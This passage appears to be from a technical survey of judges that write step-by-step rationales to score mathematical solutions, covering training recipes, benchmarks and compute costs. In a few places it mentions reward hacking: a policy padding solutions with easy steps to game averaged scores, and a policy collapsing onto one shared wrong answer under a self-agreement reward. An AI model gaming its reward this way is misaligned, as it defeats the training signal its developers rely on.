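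The second stage uses texts that the first would have thrown away. The team sampled several analyses of the same step and paired one that reached the right verdict, $Y^w$, with one that reached the wrong verdict, $Y^l$. This gave about 269,000 training samples. The judge then learns from each pair by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares it with a frozen copy of itself. For any text $Y$, let $\Delta(Y)$ be the log-probability that the judge gives the text minus the log-probability that the frozen copy gives it. The loss for a pair is

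$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(Y^w) - \Delta(Y^l)]\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls when the judge raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the frozen copy. Imitation trains the judge only on good examples, but this loss also trains it away from texts that lead to mistakes.

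Preference training, the second stage, raised ProcessBench F1 from 65.2 to 70.4. The improvement came entirely from catching more errors. Averaged over the four problem sets, accuracy on flawed solutions rose from 54% to 65%, while accuracy on correct solutions fell from 83% to 77%. The training therefore also made the judge stricter, which the F1 score alone does not show.

### Rewarding the verdict

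Xiong and colleagues dropped the teacher model. Their judge, StepWiser, receives the problem, the earlier chunks of the solution and one new chunk. It writes an analysis and ends with "Positive" or "Negative". The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the rollout label and 0 otherwise. The judge writes four responses for each chunk, and GRPO reinforces those with a reward above the group's average. Because the judge isn't given example rationales to imitate, training can favor whatever way of writing most often leads to correct verdicts.

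The mix of labels matters because the reward is so simple. Under the absolute rule, which calls a step correct if any rollout from it succeeds, 70.2% of the labels for the 1.5B policy were positive. A judge that always answers "Positive" would get an average reward of 0.702, more than one that checks every step and is right 65% of the time. Within a single group, GRPO reinforces only the right verdict, but 70% of the labels push the judge towards "Positive", which is its best guess when it can't tell whether a chunk is right. Xiong and colleagues therefore discarded positive examples until the two classes were equal, which cuts the average reward for a constant answer to 0.5.

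They also trained 7B judges without balancing. The table gives the average accuracy of the balanced and unbalanced judges over the four ProcessBench sets, under each labelling rule from the previous section.

| Labelling rule | Flawed solutions, balanced | Flawed solutions, unbalanced | Correct solutions, balanced | Correct solutions, unbalanced | F1, balanced | F1, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
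| Absolute | 55% | 28% | 53% | 69% | 53.8 | 40.0 |
| Ratio | 59% | 36% | 63% | 73% | 60.5 | 47.9 |
| Effective reward | 64% | 38% | 60% | 70% | 61.9 | 49.4 |

Without balancing, the judges missed many more errors and approved more correct solutions, as expected from a drift towards "Positive". Skipping the balancing under the ratio rule lowered F1 by 12.6 points, a surprisingly large drop given that only 56.5% of that rule's labels were positive in the one case the team reports a figure for.

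ThinkPRM learned from texts in which 92.3% of the step verdicts were positive, and it didn't collapse in this way. Its training set was balanced by solution, though not by step. Imitation probably also tolerates imbalance better because its loss covers every word of the text, so always approving does little to reduce it, whereas always approving immediately raises a reward that depends only on the verdict.

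A second problem was that the judge became overconfident. If all four texts about a chunk reach the same verdict, they receive the same reward and the group provides no training signal. With two possible verdicts, a judge that gives one of them with probability 0.5 will produce four identical verdicts 12.5% of the time. This rises to about 66% at a probability of 0.9 and 96% at 0.99. In early runs, the 7B judge's outputs quickly became less varied, and progress stopped after about 200 training steps.

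Xiong and colleagues eased this by raising a limit in GRPO. The algorithm stops rewarding changes in a token's probability beyond a fixed ratio, so that no single update alters the model too much. They raised the upper limit on this ratio to 1.28 and kept the lower limit at 0.8, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability in each update. Training the 7B judge still took about five days on eight A100s, or 960 GPU-hours, compared with 1.5 GPU-hours for the 14B version of ThinkPRM.

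### Does imitation stall?

Xiong and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is necessary because imitation stops improving the judge early. They fine-tuned the 1.5B model on a fixed set of texts, filtered for correct verdicts using the ratio rule. It scored 23.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 24.1 for a plain classifier and 36.2 for the same model trained with reinforcement learning. They also point to the training loss, which fell quickly and then levelled off at both model sizes. In their view, a fixed set of texts can't capture the complexity of judging a step by reasoning about it.

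The loss curve is weak evidence for this. The loss averages over every word of a rationale, and a rationale can be phrased in many equally good ways, so the loss would level off even if the judge's verdicts kept improving. The gap in scores is better evidence, but it comes from a small model.

Other recipes have done well with imitation. The first stage of R-PRM used only imitation and reached 65.2 with a 7B model, slightly above StepWiser's best score with majority voting (64.1). R-PRM had a 70B teacher, human labels and a base model specialised in mathematics, so the comparison doesn't show that imitation itself is better, but it suggests that the quality of the texts and labels can matter as much as the training method.

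Reinforcement learning adds less when imitation has already produced a good judge. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) describes a 4B judge that is given its own earlier verdicts and the whole solution, including the steps after the one it is judging. Later steps can show that an apparent detour was necessary. The judge writes four short analyses, on whether the step fits what came before, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, whether it helps solve the problem and whether it is valid in itself.

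The team first fine-tuned the judge on a teacher model's analyses of solutions with deliberately inserted errors. It then applied GRPO to difficult cases from PRM800K, such as long solutions and those where the error comes late. ProcessBench F1 was 72.3 after fine-tuning and 74.3 after reinforcement learning. Because the judge also reads later steps, using it to guide a step-by-step search takes extra compute, as the policy must complete each candidate before the judge can score it.

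### Supervising only the final verdict

StepWiser needs a label for every chunk, and producing those labels with rollouts takes a lot of compute. *RL Tango* (Zha, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge without step labels. The judge writes an assessment of every step, then a verdict on the whole solution. It gets a correctness reward of 1 if the final verdict agrees with a check of the final answer, regardless of its step assessments. It also gets up to 0.8 for following the format, and loses some of that if, for example, it skips the justification for a step. The idea is that a judge that checks the steps properly will get the final verdict right more often, so training should indirectly improve the step assessments.

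The judge and the policy learn together in Tango. After 40 warm-up updates for the judge, the policy takes three updates for every one the judge takes. The policy earns 1 for a right final answer. The judge also gives it $1/K$ for each step it approves and $-1/K$ for each step it rejects, where $K$ is the number of steps, so a longer solution can't earn more just by having more steps. A combined advantage blends the two signals:

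$$\hat{A} = (1 - \alpha)\,\hat{A}_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\hat{A}_{\text{step}}$$

With GRPO, the weight $\alpha$ starts at 0.1 and decays to 0.001, so the judge's scores have almost no effect by the end of training. The team chose this schedule to limit reward hacking.

Class imbalance was a problem here too, but in the opposite direction. The policy's early solutions were mostly wrong, so the judge quickly learned to answer "incorrect" every time. Zha and colleagues fixed this by weighting the judge's advantages for each class in inverse proportion to the square root of the class's size. If 80 of 100 solutions are wrong, each right solution counts twice as much as each wrong one. The wrong solutions then have twice the total weight of the right ones, instead of four times.

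The 7B policy averaged 46.1% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for the same policy trained with GRPO on final answers alone. One of these benchmarks, the AIME 2025 competition, has only 30 problems, so the widely quoted doubling of accuracy there means six correct answers instead of three.

The judge scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 32.6 for a prompted model of the same size and family. The 7B classifier trained on PRM800K had already scored 56.5, but the team's table omits it, and the team calls the judge's result the best among 7B and 8B models.

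Zha and colleagues also tested whether the policy and the judge need to learn together. They used an artificial task, joining the last letters of a list of words, because a program can label every step of it. When they froze the policy, the judge improved for a while and then levelled off. When they froze the judge, the policy made no progress for 20 training steps and finished below a policy trained with no judge. This shows that an inaccurate judge can harm the policy, but not whether the policy needs a judge that keeps learning, because they didn't test an accurate frozen judge. During joint training on this task, the judge became more accurate on individual steps, even though its reward never depended on that accuracy.

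A newer result weakens Xiong and colleagues' claim that their lead over Tango, 61.9 to 43.9, is strong evidence that step labels teach a judge more than outcomes do. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* describes TIPS, which, like Tango, rewards only the verdict on the whole solution. Trained with TIPS on 3,200 solutions labelled right or wrong, with no step labels, a 4B Qwen3 model went from 63.8 to 77.7 on ProcessBench, and a version built for longer reasoning went from 60.3 to 85.2.

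Both models were better before training than Tango's judge was after it, so a large part of the difference between the two methods comes from the models they started with. Nobody has trained the same base model on the same solutions with each kind of reward.

The team behind TIPS also gives a theoretical argument for why outcome rewards should improve step checks. Let $Z$ be the text the judge writes, $D$ the true outcome, $\mathbf{Y}$ the true step labels and $R$ whatever the judge has worked out before it starts writing. If $P_e$ is the judge's error rate on outcomes, then

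$$I(Z; \mathbf{Y} \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid \mathbf{Y}, R)$$

The left-hand side is the amount of information about the steps that the text adds. The first term on the right is how uncertain the outcome is before the judge writes anything. The second is the uncertainty corresponding to the judge's error rate, and the third is how uncertain the outcome would still be if we knew which steps were right. The bound is highest when the outcome is hard to guess before the judge writes, the judge's final verdict is usually right, and the steps nearly determine the outcome.

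The bound is too loose to explain the scores. Its right-hand side can never exceed one bit, because a right-or-wrong outcome contains at most that much information. Finding the first error in an eight-step solution means choosing among nine possibilities, including no error, which can take more than three bits. The bound also concerns what a reader could in principle infer from the text, which may differ from the labels the judge prints.

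An experiment from the same work shows how the indirect route can fail. When the team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way, the model's verdicts on whole solutions improved rapidly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then declined. The model seems to have learned to predict that a solution was wrong without locating the error. A version already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on both measures. The team suggests stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the generated texts start getting shorter, which can be checked without step labels.

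This kind of training depends on the written reasoning. When the team had the 4B model print its labels directly, the same reinforcement learning raised ProcessBench F1 by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it reasoned first. The direct version's outputs had almost no variety, and four nearly identical answers get nearly identical rewards, which leaves GRPO with little to reinforce.

Transfer from outcomes to steps was weaker on tasks where a model uses tools. Accuracy at finding the first bad action rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average for three Qwen3 models, though it fell by 3.2 points for one of them on a question-answering set. The team's explanation is that models often fail such tasks by omitting something, so no single action is clearly wrong.

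### Judges that plan and use tools

GenPRM runs one program per step at a fixed point in the text. The judge in *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) decides when to use a Python interpreter and can use it repeatedly. It first breaks the solution into small claims and plans how to check each one. It then goes through the plan, alternating between reasoning and running code, and finally gives a single verdict of "True" or "False" on the whole solution. Although it checks steps along the way, it doesn't output a separate reward for each one.

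It makes two passes over the solution. A forward pass starts from the problem and checks whether each step follows from the one before. A backward pass starts from the answer and checks it against the conditions in the problem. For the shirt, the backward pass could remove the 10% tax from the total of 34, which gives about 30.91. The discounted price is 30, so the total can't be right. This catches the error even if the forward pass accepted the wording of step 3.

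The training combines both routes. The team collected mathematics problems from public datasets, had a model write eight solutions to each, and dropped problems where all eight were right or all were wrong. Another model then wrote verification texts in the forward or the backward role, and the team kept those with the right final verdict. They trained a 4B Qwen3 model on 15,000 of these texts. They excluded the interpreter's output from the loss, so the judge didn't learn to make up results for code it hadn't run.

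GRPO then trained the judge on another 50,000 examples, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Because GRPO normalises rewards within each group, the −1 gives the same advantages as StepWiser's reward of 0 for a wrong verdict.

The team tested the judge by best-of-N, having it choose among 128 candidate solutions per problem. Its choices were correct for 79.0% of MATH500 problems, compared with 72.4% for its base model when simply prompted to judge and 70.2% for a 7B classifier PRM from the Qwen team. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the classifier did better, at 95.4% to 93.3%. The results also depended heavily on the base model, as the same recipe applied to an 8B Llama model reached only 60.6% on MATH500, well below the classifier.

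### What the training doesn't check

All of these recipes select or reward texts mainly by their verdicts, so they can reinforce false reasons. Suppose a judge trained with GRPO writes four texts about step 3 of the shirt solution. Two reject the step because tax applies to the discounted price, which is correct. A third rejects it because the discount should have been 15%, which is false and unrelated to the tax. The fourth accepts the step. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so each rejection has an advantage of about 0.58, and training reinforces the false explanation as strongly as the correct one.

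False reasons should lead to wrong verdicts more often than true ones, so rewarding right verdicts over many examples should favour sound reasons to some extent. This effect is weaker when it is easier to be right by luck. StepWiser answers one yes-or-no question at a time, so random guessing earns the reward half the time on balanced data. ThinkPRM's filter requires every verdict in a text to be right, which is much harder to achieve by chance when the solution is flawed.

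Some recipes check a little more than the verdict. GenPRM and AgentV-RL run code, which tests the calculations the judge chooses to run. Tango's format reward checks that each step has a justification, though the justification can be false.

A few recent projects do grade the reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a proof verifier trained with GRPO in which a second model, gpt-oss-120b, grades each verification text. An exact match scores 1.0, a basic match 0.75, a poor match 0.5 and a wrong overall verdict 0. *EnGRICH* (2026) turns human-written critiques into reusable criteria, then uses them to reward critiques on data without human commentary.

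*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues for supervising the critique directly but reports that good human critiques are hard and expensive to collect. This is probably the main reason most training recipes supervise only the verdict, for which large sets of labels already exist.

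## Turning a written verdict into a number, and what it costs

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning need a number from the judge, usually the probability it gives to "Yes" after writing its rationale. Some developers use only the verdict, counting "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) instead uses the verifier's confidence, to keep training stable when the signal is noisy. However, its verifier compares answers with a reference and is trained without written rationales.

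### One rationale or several

The reward depends on which rationale the judge happens to write. Suppose it writes three about step 3 of the shirt solution, which taxes the list price. The first and third notice the wrong tax base and give "Yes" probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05. The second checks only the multiplication and gives 0.97. Zhao and colleagues average over $N$ such samples:

$$\hat{r}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_\psi(\text{Yes} \mid v^{i}_{1:t}, s_t, a_t)$$

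The average here is 0.35, below their threshold of 0.5, so the step correctly fails. If the judge had written only the second rationale, the step would have passed.

A classifier gives the same text the same score every time, though that score can be wrong. A judge that writes reasons also makes systematic errors, and sampling adds random ones. Taking a majority vote over several samples reduces the random errors, but it makes a wrong verdict more likely when most of the rationales share the same mistake. If a third of the rationales wrongly accept a step, a single sample is wrong 33% of the time, a majority of three 26% and a majority of nine 14%. If two thirds wrongly accept it, going from one sample to nine raises the error rate from 67% to 86%.

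Lucky rationales do more harm when the reward is used to select among solutions. If eight wrong solutions each have a one-in-three chance of a favourable rationale, and the judge samples one rationale per solution, the chance that at least one gets a high score is 96%. Best-of-N will then prefer that solution to any correct one with an unlucky rationale. GRPO has a similar weakness. If four equally wrong solutions receive 0.02, 0.97, 0.05 and 0.03, the second has an advantage of about 1.73, the same as the only correct solution in the introduction's example.

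In practice, averaging over several rationales helps a good deal. When Zhao and colleagues' judges used eight rationales instead of one, their ProcessBench F1 rose from 57.3 to 63.4 at 1.5 billion parameters, from 75.2 to 80.5 at 7 billion and from 77.6 to 82.6 at 32 billion. The 7B judge gained 7.0 points on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH but only 2.3 on grade-school problems, where the 1.5B judge lost 1.5 points.

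A developer can also do the averaging once, while preparing the training data. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a 32B model check each of 64,000 solutions 16 times, producing about a million texts. They took a majority vote on each step and kept one text that agreed with the vote on every step. On 788 steps that the team labelled by hand, the vote matched the labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. A 14B judge trained on the selected texts scored 65.7 on ProcessBench, compared with 59.8 for one trained on single checks.

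### From step scores to a solution score

Choosing between whole solutions requires one score per solution. Common rules take the last step's score, or the minimum, product or average of all the step scores. The sensible choice depends on what the step labels mean.

A judge trained to predict whether each step is correct might score the shirt solution 0.98, 0.97, 0.35 and 0.90. The last score is high because the final addition is right. A judge trained on success rates from rollouts might score the policy's correct solution to a hard problem 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. These scores rise because less work remains after each step.

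| Rule | Flawed shirt solution, correctness scores | Correct solution to a hard problem, success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Minimum | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The first solution should score low and the second high. For correctness labels, both the minimum and the product of the step scores achieve this. *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025) defines the solution score as the product. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that all the steps are correct. For success rates, the last step's score is the natural choice, since it reflects everything before it. However, it mostly predicts whether the final answer is right, which an outcome reward model does too.

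This matching follows from the arithmetic, and real judges fit it less neatly. The product also penalises length, so four steps scored at 0.95 each give 0.81, while twenty give 0.36. The minimum is sensitive to random variation in the sampled verdicts. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, independently, a correct twenty-step solution has a 64% chance of containing at least one rejection. The average can hide a fatal error among many easy steps, and a policy in training can exploit this by adding more easy steps.

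Khalifa and colleagues avoid the choice for ThinkPRM. After the judge has checked the steps, they append the question "Is the solution correct?" and compute

$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

so the judge does the combining itself. For the classifier they compared it with, they followed earlier practice and used the last step's score. That classifier learned from PRM800K, whose labels concern correctness and mostly stop at the first error, so the rule may have understated how well it could select solutions.

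### Overconfidence and interference

A judge's scores are calibrated if about 80% of the steps it scores at 0.8 are correct, and likewise for other scores. Khalifa and colleagues warn that scores from generative PRMs can cluster near 0 and 1, partly because the probabilities of words like "yes" and "no" tend to be extreme. The rationale probably makes this worse, because after a paragraph arguing that a step is correct, "yes" is the obvious next word even if the argument is bad. Clustering also makes solutions harder to rank, since many get nearly the same score.

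Disagreement between rationales is a better sign of doubt than any one score. Ye and colleagues measure it with what they call CoT Entropy (CoT stands for chain of thought). They sample several rationales, average the resulting probabilities and compute the entropy of the average $\bar{p}$:

$$H(\bar{p}) = -\bar{p}\log \bar{p} - (1-\bar{p})\log(1-\bar{p})$$

For the three shirt rationales, the average score of 0.35 has an entropy of 0.93 bits, close to the maximum of 1. The individual scores have a mean entropy of only 0.21 bits. The remaining 0.72 bits come from disagreement between the rationales. In the team's experiments, this disagreement predicted the judge's mistakes almost as well as the total entropy did.

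They tested the method on 1,152 steps from PRM800K, with ten rationales per step from a prompted 72B mathematics model. Given one right verdict and one wrong verdict, the method assigned more uncertainty to the wrong one about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. An existing method that compares the wording of the rationales did so 66% of the time, a difference within the noise. Replacing the probabilities with a count of verdicts worked less well, so the probabilities carry some information even when they are bunched together.

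A developer could use such a measure to ignore the most doubtful verdicts, and the judge's F1 improved on the remaining steps. But at 68%, the measure is a weak filter, and it can't catch an error that all ten rationales share. Ye and colleagues left its use in search and reinforcement learning to future work.

Khalifa and colleagues describe another defect, which they call step label interference. Once the judge has labeled one step incorrect, it becomes more likely to label later steps incorrect too. Some of this is reasonable, because a step that builds on a wrong number is often wrong itself. But if the first rejection was a mistake, it can lower the scores for the rest of a correct solution. Sampling more verdicts for the same step after the same text wouldn't help, though sampling the whole check again might. StepWiser, which judges one chunk at a time, is given the earlier chunks without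 its own verdicts on them. That should reduce the interference, but it requires a separate call for every chunk.

### More samples or longer rationales

Extra computation can go into several independent checks or into one longer check. To lengthen a check, Khalifa and colleagues add a phrase such as "Let's verify again" and let the judge continue. They compared the two approaches at the same token budget, using two and four rounds of checking to select among solutions by a 14B policy. The results were close, though independent checks did slightly better in some cases. Independent checks can also run in parallel, so they finish sooner.

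How much a judge benefits from longer checking depends on its training. On 200 Omni-MATH problems from ProcessBench, ThinkPRM benefited more from writing longer checks than the same base model did when only prompted to judge. The untrained judge's accuracy dropped after 16,000 tokens, which fits the looping and repetition that the team had already found in untrained judges' longest outputs.

### When majority voting is the better buy

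Khalifa and colleagues argue that the accuracy of generative PRMs justifies the extra computation. However, their main best-of-N comparisons give each method the same number of solutions without counting the computation used to check them. That computation could instead be used to generate more solutions and take a majority vote over their final answers.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at equal compute. They used the same model, or a fine-tuned copy of it, to solve problems and to judge whole solutions. If a check is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, then $S$ solutions with $V$ checks each cost

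$$C(S, V) = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

in units of one solution. Their fine-tuned judges had $\lambda = 2$, so one solution with 32 checks costs as much as 65 unchecked solutions. At an equal number of solutions, the judge looked four times as efficient as voting. At equal compute, voting won at low budgets in every setting they tried. The multiples below are relative to the compute at which voting reaches its best score.

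| Model | Judge | Problems | Compute to match voting | Gain over voting at a higher budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned | MATH | 8× | 3.8% at 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | MATH | 64× | 5.4% at 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% at 64× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned | AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double at 256× |
| QwQ-32B | Prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% at 16× |

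Voting loses its lead because it stops improving, at around 128 solutions for the 8B Llama model on MATH. After that, more solutions repeat the same common wrong answers, but a judge can still pick out a correct answer that few solutions reach. The judge therefore helps most on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH.

The smaller gains in the table are uncertain. The MATH tests used 128 problems, so a 3.8% gain is at most five problems. The compute multiples also depend on how good the judge is. Fine-tuning cut the compute needed for a given accuracy by a factor of up to 16 compared with prompting, so the multiples might be smaller with a better judge today.

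Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to split a compute budget $C$ between generating solutions and checking them, once the budget is large enough to make a judge worthwhile. The best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per solution as $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the compute, the best split would therefore use about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

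### When a classifier is the better buy

Adding a classifier to a majority vote takes almost no extra compute. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5B classifier to score whole solutions and combined it with voting in two ways. The simpler way adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each final answer and picks the answer with the largest total.

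Suppose a policy attempts the shirt problem eight times. Four solutions end in 34 and score 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. Three end in the correct 33 and score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. One omits the tax, ends in 30 and scores 0.95. A plain vote picks 34 and best-of-N picks 30. The weighted vote picks 33, whose scores total 2.4, against 1.2 for 34 and 0.95 for 30.

On AIME 2025, with 32 solutions per problem, the classifier's scores beat the plain vote only when combined with vote counts. Best-of-N scored 60.8%, compared with 66.6% for the plain vote. The weighted vote scored 68.8%. The other combination, which averages the scores behind each answer and subtracts a penalty for answers with few solutions, scored 69.1%.

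Generating those 32 solutions with a 32B model took about $2.0 \times 10^{16}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs). Scoring them with the classifier added 2%. Having Heimdall, a 32B judge, write one check of each solution took $3.1 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs, about 76 times as much compute as the classifier used. Heimdall has around 20 times as many parameters as the classifier, which explains much of the gap. Writing out the checks accounts for the remaining factor of roughly four.

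Montgomery and colleagues also combined Heimdall's scores with voting, and compared both approaches on AIME 2025 with the same total compute budget. With one written check per solution, the classifier did better at every number of solutions they tried, up to 128. With two checks per solution, Heimdall's best setting, the classifier did better below $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs (22.5 minutes per problem on one H100 GPU), and Heimdall did better above that.

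The headline result, a lead of 15.3 percentage points for the classifier, is less impressive than it sounds. It was measured at a budget of 13.8 minutes, which by the team's own timings is just enough for Heimdall to check one solution twice. A judge can't improve the answer when it has only one candidate, and the classifier had time for 16. With about two more minutes, Heimdall could handle four candidates, and the lead fell to 2.8 points.

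None of these comparisons includes a judge that scores individual steps. Such a judge can stop a bad solution early, which saves tokens that a whole-solution judge would require. But it may use more compute per solution, especially if it writes a program for every step, as GenPRM does. Voting needs final answers that can be counted, so it can't replace a judge for proofs or for choosing between half-finished solutions.

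### Running the judge during training

In reinforcement learning, the judge has to check every solution the policy samples. Rahman and colleagues trained a 7B policy on 17,000 problems with 16 solutions each, so their judge has to check 272,000 solutions in one pass through the data. The judge has 14 billion parameters and writes a rationale for each step.

The cost of generating text is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If the judge has $P_J$ parameters and the policy $P_\pi$, adding the judge multiplies the cost of generation by

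$$1 + \frac{P_J}{P_\pi}\,\lambda V$$

If the judge is twice the policy's size and writes one check as long as the solution, the factor is 3. If the check is twice as long as the solution, the factor is 5. Averaging over eight checks of the shorter length raises it to 17. These figures leave out the judge's reading of each solution, which would increase its share of the compute, and the policy updates, which the run needs anyway.

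Montgomery and colleagues timed these steps while a model was answering questions, not during training. Generating sixteen solutions to an AIME problem took 783 seconds on one GPU. Sixteen written checks took 993 seconds, and sixteen classifier scores took less than one second. A training system would process many problems at once, so the ratio matters more than the absolute times.

When the final answers are known, a program can check the policy's answers against them with almost no compute, so a written judge justifies its extra compute only through what it adds about the steps. When they aren't known, the low-compute option from the previous comparisons is much less attractive. Rahman and colleagues tried rewarding the policy for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 answers. This initially worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, but it collapsed after 150 training steps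 because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

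## Whether written reasons make step judgements more accurate

On fixed mathematics tests, a judge that writes its reasons usually finds errors more accurately than one trained on the same labels to answer immediately. The advantage is roughly 9 to 15 points of ProcessBench F1 for models with 7 billion parameters, but it nearly disappears for a much smaller model. Outside mathematics, there is little evidence, and some of it is negative. Most published comparisons change several things at once, such as the number of labels or the amount of computation, so the measured advantage depends heavily on the comparison.

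### The same solutions, with and without rationales

In one of the most direct tests of whether written reasons help, Zhao and colleagues trained two 7B judges on the same 23,000 examples. GenPRM learned from an analysis in words, a program and a verdict for each step. The other judge learned from the verdicts alone, answering only "Yes" or "No". It scored 60.0 on ProcessBench, while GenPRM scored 75.2 with one rationale per step and 80.5 with eight.

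The two judges were trained on the same solutions and step labels, but GenPRM also learned from text written by QwQ-32B, a larger model, and that text carries far more information than one word per step. GenPRM used more computation when judging, too. Zhao and colleagues started from models that had learned to reason at length before answering, so having to answer at once may have handicapped the direct judge.

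Training a classifier on more data seems to give much of the improvement that rationales gave. A 7B classifier from the Qwen team, trained on about fifteen times as many examples, scored 73.5, nearly as high as GenPRM with a single rationale. The 72B version scored 78.3, slightly above the 77.6 of a 32B GenPRM.

Zhao and colleagues also separated the written analysis from the code. Every judge in this table that writes before giving its verdict does so eight times per step.

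| Training texts contain | Judge writes before its verdict | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | Nothing | 60.0 |
| Programs | A program, which nobody runs | 64.2 |
| Programs | A program, with its output | 69.6 |
| Analyses | An analysis | 78.8 |
| Analyses and programs | An analysis | 79.3 |
| Analyses and programs | An analysis and a program, which nobody runs | 79.9 |
| Analyses and programs | An analysis and a program, with its output | 80.5 |

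The gap between 60.0 and 78.8 overstates the value of an analysis, because only the second judge benefits from repeated sampling. Using eight samples raised the full GenPRM's score by 5.3 points. If the gain was about the same for the judge that writes only analyses, a single analysis accounts for 13 or 14 points of the gap.

Code matters much less than written analysis. Running the program adds 5.4 points when the judge writes only code, but 0.6 when it has also written an analysis. On OlympiadBench, the judge trained only on analyses scored 80.5, compared with 78.4 for the full version. Developers who would rather not run model-written programs therefore lose little accuracy by using analyses alone.

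### Removing the reasons from StepWiser

StepWiser avoids the problem of the larger teacher because its judge learns by reinforcement learning from texts it writes itself. Xiong and colleagues removed the reasons and the reinforcement learning in separate comparisons. All the judges below learned from rollout labels under the ratio rule.

| Judge | F1, 1.5B | F1, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, fine-tuned | 24.1 | 35.7 |
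| Verdict only, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Reasons first, fine-tuned on filtered texts | 23.1 | not reported |
| Reasons first, reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

The 7-billion-parameter judge beats the classifier by 24.8 points. About half of that gain comes from reinforcement learning, which raises the score of a judge that writes no reasons from 35.7 to 47.9. Writing reasons adds the other 12.6 points. At 1.5 billion parameters, reinforcement learning adds 10.2 points and writing reasons adds only 1.9.

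Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference between model sizes to the stronger model being better at reasoning and able to use that ability when it writes an analysis. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from two models in one family.

A subtler problem with this kind of control is that reinforcement learning can fail on a judge that writes nothing. In *CoVerRL* (2026), a 1.7B verifier of whole solutions collapsed within 100 training steps to stock sentences such as "The answer is correct" when the researchers turned its reasoning off, and its accuracy stayed below the reasoning version's throughout. The TIPS experiment described earlier, in which a direct judge gained 0.7 points from training and a reasoning one 13.9, may have the same weakness. Both results show that a direct judge is hard to train this way, but not how accurate one could become. StepWiser's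 direct 7B judge gained 12 points from reinforcement learning, so the remaining gap between it and the reasoning judge is more convincing evidence that written reasons help.

### Different labels and different teachers

The best-known comparison is less controlled. Khalifa and colleagues trained their 14B ThinkPRM on about 8,000 step labels and a classifier from the same base model on 712,000. ThinkPRM scored up to 8 F1 points higher than the classifier on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench.

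The classifier was trained on more labels, but ThinkPRM had nearly every other advantage. The base model had already learned to reason at length, and turning it into a classifier discarded both that skill and its ability to write. ThinkPRM kept both and needed only a thousand texts to learn to use them for checking. The experiment is therefore good evidence that having a reasoning model write reasons is a way to turn it into a judge with little training data, but it doesn't show how much the writing contributes when the number of labels is equal.

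Khalifa and colleagues also tested both judges on subjects that were not in their training as judges. ThinkPRM led by 8 points on physics questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and by 4.5 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The physics set has 86 questions and the programming set has 200, so these leads amount to about seven physics questions and nine programming problems. Part of the gap in physics arose because the classifier's choices got much worse when it had 32 solutions to choose from.

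R-PRM, by She and colleagues, kept the labels closer to equal. Its judge and the Qwen team's PRM800K classifier both started from 7B Qwen2.5-Math models and learned from the same human-labelled dataset. The paper's table lists the classifier's average as 58.5, but the four scores in that row average 56.5. Measured against 56.5, the judge leads by 8.7 points after imitation training and by 13.9 once preference training is added. The judge also had help that the classifier lacked. It learned from analyses written by a 70B model and averaged ten analyses per step at test time.

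Part of this advantage comes from how F1 treats a strict judge. Averaged over the four problem sets, the results were:

| Judge | Finds the first error | Passes a correct solution | Simple average | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 42% | 90% | 65.7 | 56.5 |
| R-PRM, imitation | 54% | 83% | 68.6 | 65.2 |
| R-PRM, both stages | 65% | 77% | 70.9 | 70.4 |

For a given average, the harmonic mean is lower when the two accuracies are further apart, so a lenient judge can raise its F1 by rejecting more, even if it gets little better at telling right from wrong. The simple average rises by 5.2 points, while F1 rises by 13.9. Changing a classifier's cut-off can also make it stricter. On OlympiadBench, the final R-PRM passed only 68% of correct solutions, compared with 87% for the classifier, which would be a real drawback wherever false alarms are harmful.

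Xiong and colleagues report in StepWiser that their judge without reasons was worse at recognising both correct and incorrect steps, so strictness doesn't seem to explain the result.

### Easy and hard problems

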